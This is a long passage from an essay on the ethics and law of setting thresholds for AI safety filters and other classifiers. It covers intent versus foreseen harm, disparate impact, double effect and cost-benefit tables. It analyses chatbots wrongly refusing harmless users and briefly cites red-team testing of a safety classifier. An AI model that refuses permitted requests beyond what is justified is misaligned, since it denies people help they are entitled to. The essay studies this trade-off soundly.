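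Justice Thurgood Marshall, in dissent, would have made the state prove that sex played no part. He noted that a law can have several purposes, so legislators who wanted to help veterans could also have wanted to keep women in certain jobs. For decades, the state had exempted posts "especially calling for women" from the preference, and many of these were low-grade clerical jobs. To Marshall, this showed that legislators had understood the effect on women and chosen to soften it only for jobs that women traditionally did. Under his approach, the agency would have to explain why it kept the threshold, and its records of the alternatives it considered would matter much more.

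The constitutional rule in *Feeney* binds governments, not private companies. Companies may still be liable under other laws, some of which don't require intent.

### Disparate impact after the 2025 order

In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), a company required a school diploma and test results that excluded far more Black applicants than white ones and had no proven connection with the work. The Supreme Court ruled that practices "neutral on their face, and even neutral in terms of intent" can be unlawful, a principle lawyers call disparate impact (ruling reproduced in Open Casebook's *Employment Module*).

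Suppose an employer rejects any application that a detector marks as written by AI. The detector wrongly marks 20% of honest applications from people born abroad and 4% of those from everyone else. Rejected applicants could sue even though the employer wanted only to stop cheating. The employer would have to show that the detector is related to the job and necessary for the business. Even then, it could lose if it had refused an alternative that worked as well and excluded fewer people, such as a short telephone interview.

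The federal government has largely stopped enforcing this kind of rule. Executive Order 14281, signed in April 2025, directed agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible", according to Cooley's *DOJ Ends Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI, Narrowing Civil Rights Enforcement*. Several agencies have since changed their rules:

- **Federally funded programmes.** The Department of Justice (2025) removed disparate-impact liability from its regulations under Title VI, which forbids racial discrimination by recipients of federal money. The Department of the Interior (2026) and the Department of Transportation followed in May and June 2026. The health department did so on 24 July, according to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*.
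- **Lending.** In April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau adopted a rule ending its use of disparate impact under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, as described in Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026).
- **Housing.** The housing department proposed in January 2026 to withdraw its rules on disparate impact and leave the question to the courts, according to Orrick's *HUD moves to eliminate disparate impact rules under Fair Housing Act* (2026).

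An executive order can't repeal a statute. Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, so the rejected applicants can still sue. The Supreme Court recognised similar claims in housing in 2015. But private plaintiffs have been unable to bring disparate-impact claims under Title VI since *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), as the National Law Review notes. No federal disparate-impact law clearly covers a chatbot that refuses more harmless questions in one dialect than in another.

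### Texas and the European Union

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act took effect on 1 January 2026. Its central chapter, the Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), forbids developing or deploying an AI system "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate" against a protected class, such as a race, sex or religion. It adds that a disparate impact is "not sufficient by itself" to demonstrate that intent. A company therefore doesn't break this rule merely by keeping a threshold that it knows produces more errors for one group. The words "by itself" still allow a court to consider that disparity alongside other evidence, such as messages in which managers say they want fewer users from the group.

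Only the state's attorney general can sue under the act, and must first give the company 60 days to correct the violation. The attorney general may also demand the company's performance measures and any known limitations of the system. Penalties are $10,000 to $12,000 for each violation the company could have corrected, and $80,000 to $200,000 for each one it could not. A company is not liable for a violation that it discovers through testing. This defence is odd for an intentional wrong, because people usually know their own intentions without a test, but it gives companies less reason to avoid measuring errors. Driscoll (2026) reported in June that the state had not yet sued or penalised anyone under the act.

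Indirect discrimination under EU law doesn't depend on intent. Under the Racial Equality Directive of 2000, which covers employment, education, housing and services open to the public, it occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts people of one racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. This test is closer to double effect's requirement of a proportionate reason, while *Feeney* concerns whether the harm is an end or a means.

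A Bulgarian case from 2015, *CHEZ*, resembles the coastal advertiser's. An electricity company usually put meters at a height of about 1.7 metres, but in a mainly Roma district it put them six or seven metres up, saying that people there often tampered with them. Residents who had never tampered with a meter could no longer read their own. The EU's Court of Justice accepted that preventing theft was a legitimate aim. It told the Bulgarian court to examine whether the company could have protected its meters in a less harmful way, and whether the burden on residents was excessive. The jobs website could face the same questions about the 240 honest adverts it removes.

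The directive has limits. In *Jyske Finans* (2017), a lender demanded extra identification from customers born outside the EU and a few neighbouring countries. The court found no indirect ethnic discrimination, because the rule didn't particularly disadvantage people of any one ethnic origin. A filter that handles every language except English badly might fall outside the directive for a similar reason, but one that makes most of its errors on Romani might not. A separate directive prohibits religious discrimination only at work, so it doesn't cover a public chatbot that misclassifies Muslim users' prayers.

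### Would separate thresholds be fairer?

The agency could reduce the gap by using a higher threshold for members of the coastal minority. But it would then treat two advertisers differently because of their ethnicity, even if both had the same 60% chance of being fraudulent. Under the standard in *Feeney*, the agency only foresaw the original gap, but it would intend the unequal treatment used to reduce it.

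American employment law strictly limits such corrections. Since 1991, it has forbidden employers to use different cutoff scores for different races on tests. New Haven threw out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done much better than Black ones and the city feared a disparate-impact lawsuit. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that this was itself unlawful discrimination, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost such a lawsuit.

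How a team closes the gap also affects what it intends. If it raises the threshold for the coast, it aims to spare honest advertisers and foresees that more frauds will get through. If it instead removes more hill adverts until the false-positive rate there also reaches 40%, it needs 240 more honest hill employers to lose their adverts. The team then intends those errors as a means, because its plan to equalise the rates would fail without them.

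The objection to separate thresholds is much weaker when the same score corresponds to different probabilities for different groups. Long gives the example of a risk score of 8 that corresponds to an 80% chance of rearrest for white defendants but only 60% for Black defendants. A judge who detains everyone with an 8 in effect applies a lower probability threshold to Black defendants. Correcting the scores, or setting each group's threshold at the same probability of rearrest, removes this unequal treatment.

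A moderator can fairly easily set separate thresholds for French and Portuguese, because the threshold depends on the language of the post and not on who wrote it. Dialects are harder because the system would have to guess which one a person was using, which can come close to guessing their race. Training the classifier on more examples of the dialect, labelled by people who speak it, avoids this problem and may reduce misses too.

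### Keeping a gap after measuring it

A team can leave a gap in error rates between groups without caring less about the group that suffers more errors. On the jobs website, the team applies the same standard to every advert, and raising the threshold for coastal adverts would expose more people to fraud. Someone can think the coastal advertisers deserve better and still accept that the team has given their losses full weight.

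Suppose a platform's classifier is miscalibrated and overestimates how likely posts in a minority dialect are to be abusive. The same threshold then removes standard English posts that are at least 50% likely to be abusive and dialect posts that are only 20% likely to be. Under the cost rule, a 50% cutoff treats a wrongful removal as exactly as bad as a miss, and a 20% cutoff treats it as only a quarter as bad. If misses are equally serious in both cases, the platform is in effect giving a dialect speaker's loss a quarter of the weight it gives anyone else's.

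Before the team measured the gap, this may have been an honest mistake. Once the team knows, it needs a reason for leaving the lower weight in place. In 1989, the legal scholar David Strauss proposed asking whether the decision would have been the same if the burden had fallen on the other group. A company's spending may help answer this. If it paid $100,000 to correct an error that affected 2,000 speakers of standard English, but won't pay $20,000 to correct an equally serious one that affects 2,000 dialect speakers, it probably cares less about the second group. It can't claim to have treated their losses as equally important, even though it doesn't intend their posts to disappear and may have no discriminatory purpose under *Feeney*.

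## If the harm is only foreseen, what must the designer still justify?

The designer of the chemical weapons filter can truthfully say that she foresaw the refusal of the beekeeper's question but did not intend it. Some philosophers think this has no bearing on whether she was right to set the threshold where she did. Defenders of double effect think it has some bearing, but they too would ask her to justify her false positives.

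### Does intention affect what is permissible?

Consequentialists hold that an intended harm is no worse in itself than an equally certain foreseen one, because the beekeeper treats her hive a week late either way. McMahan (2009), in *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War*, notes that many philosophers who reject consequentialism have also come to attack double effect. He defends the doctrine but thinks it has probably become a minority position among moral philosophers.

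Judith Jarvis Thomson is one of these critics. In an example of hers that McMahan quotes, a pilot asks whether he may bomb a military site next to a children's hospital. Thomson thinks it would be absurd to reply that he may if he is aiming at the site but not if he is aiming at the children. The answer depends on what the bombs will do, which the pilot can't discover by examining his own mind. She also describes a doctor who hates a dying patient and enjoys giving him a lethal dose of the only drug that will relieve his pain. The doctor has a serious moral fault, but the patient shouldn't have to wait for a kinder doctor.

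T. M. Scanlon develops this objection in Scanlon and Dancy's *Intention and Permissibility*. He distinguishes using a moral principle to decide what to do from using it afterwards to assess how someone decided. If you break a promise to make money, we may say that you were wrong to treat the money as a good enough reason, but the act was wrong because you had promised. In the same way, Scanlon argues, terror bombing is wrong because frightening the public does not justify killing civilians, whatever the pilot intends. A raid that destroys a weapons factory and also frightens the public is permissible only if destroying the factory is enough to justify the raid.

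Suppose two companies use identical classifiers and both choose threshold A to stop chemical attacks, but one company's manager also dislikes beekeepers and enjoys refusing them. On Scanlon's view, either both companies may use the threshold or neither may. The manager reasons badly, and we have reason to worry about whether he would adopt a better classifier, but his pleasure doesn't change what the filter does today. Scanlon could also condemn the platform that closes innocent accounts to frighten abusers. He could argue, without mentioning the platform's intention, that other people's fear can't justify taking away an innocent person's account. He leaves open whether intention might make an act wrong in other kinds of cases.

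### Replies from defenders

McMahan answers that people seldom decide what they may do by examining their intentions, because they usually form an intention only after deciding. But a pilot who already plans to terrorise the enemy can sensibly ask whether he may drop the bombs for that reason, and the answer is no.

Thomson's case of Alfred challenges the view that a bad intention can make an act wrong. Alfred wants his wife dead and plans to give her what he thinks is poison, but it is actually the only cure for her illness. If his intention makes giving it to her wrong, he seems morally required to let her die. McMahan replies that Alfred would act wrongly, but that we should encourage him anyway, because saving her life matters far more than preventing his wrongdoing. Walen likewise argues that even if we may encourage an act whatever the person's intention, it doesn't follow that the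 person may perform it with any intention. So a company may adopt an engineer's proposed threshold because it is the best one available, even if the engineer proposed it out of spite.

McMahan also argues that his opponents' reasoning threatens the distinction between doing harm and allowing it, which many of them accept. Suppose a murderer is about to kill an innocent man, and you could save him only by breaking several of your own bones. You are morally permitted to refuse. Suppose instead that you kill the man yourself a moment earlier, so that doctors can use his organs to save several other people. He would have died anyway, so it is hard to say how you have made him worse off, yet killing him still seems wrong. If so, an agent's relation to a harm can matter even when the victim ends up no worse off. A designer who counts doing harm as twice as bad as allowing it has already accepted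 this, and needs some other reason to dismiss intention.

Some of the disagreement may arise because people are discussing different versions of double effect. According to Wołk, Scanlon's later book *Moral Dimensions* argues against a version in which permissibility depends solely on intention. Mangan's four conditions also require a proportionately grave reason for the harm.

### Can a state or a large company say it only foresaw the harm?

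David Enoch, in *Intending, Foreseeing, and the State* (2007), argues that even if the distinction between intended and foreseen harm matters for individuals, it has no moral weight of its own when a state acts. Roughly, an individual may care especially about not doing wrong herself, but a state is responsible for what its policies do to people, including the effects it didn't want. Suppose a health minister closes a rural hospital, knowing that some patients will die on the longer journey to the next one. She can defend the closure by showing that the money will save more lives elsewhere, but not by saying that she never meant those patients to die.

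This is convincing about what the minister has to justify, but it doesn't show that a state's intentions never matter. Suppose one state convicts 100 innocent people through honest mistakes, and another frames 100 innocent people to deter crime. Most of us think the second state does something worse. Enoch could reply that framing people destroys trust in the courts, but framing them would still seem worse even if nobody ever found out.

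Companies that set rules for millions of people resemble states in that they apply one policy to strangers, know its effects mainly through statistics, and often have no single person whose intention explains it. But a company has no general duty to look after everyone's welfare, and its customers can often leave. A bakery, for example, doesn't owe its customers a public justification when it stops making rye bread.

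Enoch's argument therefore applies best to companies when they do what we normally expect a state to do, such as deciding who is too dangerous to receive information or reporting people to the police. A company that defends a low threshold by saying it will save lives claims to act for the public. The beekeepers are part of that public, so the company can't treat their losses as outside its responsibility.

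### Why do people call unwanted errors intentional?

Users who suffer from a company's mistakes often say that it harmed them on purpose. Knobe (2003), in *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, tested how people make such judgements by giving 78 people in a Manhattan park a story about a company chairman who approves a new programme because it will make money. Some read that the programme would also harm the environment, and the others read that it would help. In both versions, the chairman says he doesn't care at all about this effect.

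When the programme harmed the environment, 82% of participants said the chairman had harmed it intentionally. When the programme helped the environment, only 23% said he had helped it intentionally. Knobe got a similar result from 42 people who read about a lieutenant sending soldiers into or out of the line of fire. *The Knobe Effect* lists further studies that replicated the finding with other cases, cultures and age groups.

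The chairman's plan is the same in both stories, so it can't explain the difference. People seem to say he harmed the environment "intentionally" partly because they disapprove, but they don't likewise say that harming it was his intention. In a follow-up with 63 people, reported in *Intention, Intentional Action and Moral Considerations*, Knobe asked some participants whether the chairman harmed the environment intentionally and others whether it was his intention to harm it.

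| Answered yes | Harmed the environment | Helped the environment |
|---|---|---|
| He did it "intentionally" | 87% | 20% |
| It was his "intention" | 29% | 0% |

This is close to Duff's distinction between what people intend and what they bring about intentionally. A user who says a platform closed her account intentionally may mean it knew the risk and went ahead without a good enough reason. She may be right, but her complaint isn't evidence that the platform wanted to close innocent accounts.

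Critics of double effect can use the same results. If we call a harm intended because we already think it wrong, we can't then use the intention to explain why it is wrong. Defenders can answer that the failure test doesn't depend on whether we approve of the plan, and that 71% of those asked about the chairman's intention to harm gave the same answer as the test. But a jury deciding whether a company meant to harm its users could include several people who would answer like the other 29%. The chairman's indifference may also have affected the answers, and Knobe's experiments don't show how people would judge a designer who had spent months trying to reduce her false positives.

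### What double effect still requires

Double effect requires a proportionately grave reason for causing harm, and judging proportion takes more than counting the people affected. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the Catholic tradition also considers how bad the harm is, how certain it is and how closely it depends on the act. Critics call the requirement vague and argue that the verdict comes entirely from the detailed principles we use to apply it. They have a point about thresholds, because the requirement gives a designer very little guidance until she has estimated how much a refusal would hurt a beekeeper and how much a missed attack would hurt its victims.

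A proportionate harm can also be larger than it needs to be. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the political philosopher Michael Walzer argued that soldiers must not intend civilian deaths and must also try to reduce the ones they foresee, even at some risk to themselves. One of his examples is the Free French pilots who bombed targets in occupied France during the Second World War. They flew very low to bomb more accurately, though this made them easier to shoot down. Walzer gave no formula for how much risk soldiers must accept.

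The burdens a company would bear are expense, staff time and delay rather than danger to its employees. Under Walzer's requirement, it should therefore spend more on its classifier, hire reviewers or release a product later. Simply raising the threshold would spare some harmless users, but most of the burden would fall on the future victims of missed attacks rather than on the company.

The laws of war similarly require armed forces to take precautions, give civilians advance warning where circumstances permit and move civilians away from military targets where feasible. A company can warn beekeepers before spring that its filter blocks questions about acid vapour, so that they have time to find a manual. It can also verify professionals and exempt them from the filter, which roughly corresponds to moving civilians away from a target. However, a detailed warning about which subjects are blocked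 might also help attackers.

People who appeal to double effect sometimes assume too quickly that a harm is unavoidable. The standard medical example is a doctor who gives a dying patient opioids for pain, foreseeing that they will hasten death. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that research doesn't support the belief that carefully given opioids hasten death, and that this mistaken belief may lead doctors to undertreat pain. A designer who considers 10,000 wrongful blocks necessary for safety should likewise check whether the same safety is possible with fewer.

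### Better classifiers and milder responses

In breast cancer screening, a better process can find more cancers without raising more false alarms. A Swedish trial compared the usual reading of each scan by two radiologists with AI-supported reading (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). Researchers randomly assigned 105,915 women to the two methods, and the AI assigned each scan to one or two radiologists (The ASCO Post, *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*).

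Radiologists using AI found 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for those without it. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer correctly received a negative result, according to the medical reference service epocrates. That means roughly 800 false alarms in each group. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports that the researchers thought the findings could justify introducing AI into screening programmes. Earlier results from the trial showed that AI also cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. If the clinics had simply recalled women on weaker evidence instead of using AI, they would probably have found more cancers but also raised more false alarms.

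The response to a suspicious scan is also fairly mild. In the earlier results, only about 28% of the women recalled in the AI group had cancer. That precision would be indefensible if recalled women went straight to surgery, but they have further tests first. The false-alarm rate doesn't capture every harm, though, because screening can also find real cancers that would never have caused trouble.

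Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a similar arrangement for chatbots. A program that needs little compute screens every exchange by reading the model's internal activity, then sends suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. Because the first stage doesn't refuse anyone, it can tolerate many more false positives. The system adds about 1% to the compute needed to run the model, compared with 23.7% for the first version. In 198,000 attempts to defeat it, testers found one high-risk vulnerability. It is hard for a company to reject such a light second check as too expensive, though the check can also clear a real attacker by mistake.

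Even when the company can't improve the classifier any further, it can still reduce the harm each error does. If blocked requests fall back to a weaker model, the beekeeper may lose very little. Verified access helps the virologist, but she has to prove who she is, and an honest amateur may have no credentials to show. An appeal helps only after the mistake, so it does little for a nurse who needs an answer now. The company should also revisit its threshold when its tools improve, as Anthropic did when it narrowed Fable 5's biology block.

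A milder response can justify a lower threshold. Suppose a miss is 450 times as bad as wrongly refusing a user. If the company replaces the refusal with a weaker answer that is only a tenth as bad, a miss becomes 4,500 times as bad as a false positive, and the threshold that minimizes expected harm falls from about 0.22% to 0.022%. More people then suffer a smaller loss. The company still has to measure that loss honestly, because it will be tempted to assume that users who don't complain have lost nothing.

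### Thresholds A and B with better options

In the opening example, with 100 harmful requests in a million, thresholds A and B are equally bad if a miss is 450 times as bad as a refusal. A designer with no other options could defend either.

Suppose the company can add two measures:

- **A second check.** Employees read everything that scores above threshold A. They clear 95% of the harmless requests, but also mistakenly clear four of the 90 harmful ones.
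- **A fallback.** A weaker model answers instead, which costs a harmless user a tenth as much as a refusal and gives attackers nothing useful.

The table converts each option's total harm into an equivalent number of refusals.

| Option | Misses | Harmless requests affected | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold A | 10 | 10,000 refused | 14,500 |
| Threshold B | 30 | 1,000 refused | 14,500 |
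| Threshold A with second check | 14 | 500 refused | 6,800 |
| Threshold A with fallback | 10 | 10,000 get a weaker answer | 5,500 |
| Threshold A with both | 14 | 500 get a weaker answer | 6,350 |

The second check produces fewer errors of both kinds than threshold B. At a minute per request and $30 an hour, it costs about $5,000, or 53 cents for each harmless user it spares a refusal. Users may have to wait for their answers, but it is hard to see how a large company could justify choosing threshold B to save that money.

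The fallback does better still, but adding the second check to it makes the outcome worse. The check would spare 9,500 people a weaker answer, which is as good as preventing 950 refusals, but it would let four more attacks through, which is as bad as 1,800 more refusals. Walzer's requirement doesn't support adding the check either, because most of the burden would fall on the victims of those attacks.

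The result depends heavily on the weaker model being useless to attackers. If that model gave three of the 90 the help they wanted, the fallback would in effect have 13 misses and a total harm of 6,850, slightly more than the second check with refusals. The company therefore needs to test the weaker model on harmful requests before relying on it.

The company also needs to know who gets the weaker answers. Suppose half of them go to 100 beekeepers, who each receive 50. The company could verify these beekeepers for $20 each and exempt them from the filter. That would cost $2,000, or 40 cents for each weaker answer avoided, and would reduce the total harm from 5,500 to 5,000 if nobody misused the accounts.

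### Would different moral theories choose differently?

A consequentialist, a defender of double effect and an ex ante contractualist would all prefer the second check to threshold B if the company could easily afford it. The second check does less harm in total, reduces the harm the designer foresees and, provided it also works for beekeepers, improves everyone's prospects. None of them would accept a low error rate alone as a justification.

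A consequentialist and an ex ante contractualist could disagree about exempting the beekeepers. Suppose attackers steal some of the verified accounts, so that two more attacks get through. The total harm would be equivalent to 5,900 refusals with the exemption and 5,500 without it, so the consequentialist would reject the exemption. The contractualist compares individual burdens. Each beekeeper would bear a loss equal to five refusals without the exemption. The exemption would add danger equivalent to 900 refusals, but if a million people share that danger equally, each bears less than a thousandth of a refusal. The beekeepers have the stronger complaint, so the contractualist would exempt them.

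Double effect doesn't settle this disagreement, because the company intends neither the weaker answers nor the attacks. But Walzer requires it to look for a solution at its own expense. If security keys costing $50 each would prevent the thefts, the company could protect both groups for $7,000, including the original checks. A consequentialist would support this if sparing someone a refusal is worth more than $14. Walzer would expect the company to pay something because it imposes the harm, though his account doesn't establish whether $7,000 is enough or too much.

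The theories also differ when a company uses innocent people. Suppose a manager proposes to frighten off attackers by suspending 300 users whom the company knows to be harmless. Each suspension is as bad as ten refusals, so the total harm equals 3,000 refusals. The plan would deter eight of the ten attackers whom the filter would otherwise miss, preventing harm equal to 3,600 refusals. On these figures, a consequentialist should approve. She could object that the plan would destroy users' trust if they found out, but that objection depends on how likely they are to find out.

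An ex ante contractualist who follows Frick would reject the plan even if the company picked the 300 by lottery, because the company could not justify the plan to a user it had picked and knew to be innocent.

A defender of double effect would object that the suspensions are the means of frightening attackers. On Quinn's graded view, a harm used as a means needs more benefit to justify it than a side effect does. If such a harm counts double, the suspensions are as bad as 6,000 refusals and the plan fails. But Quinn's view doesn't specify the factor, and the plan would pass here with any factor below 1.2.
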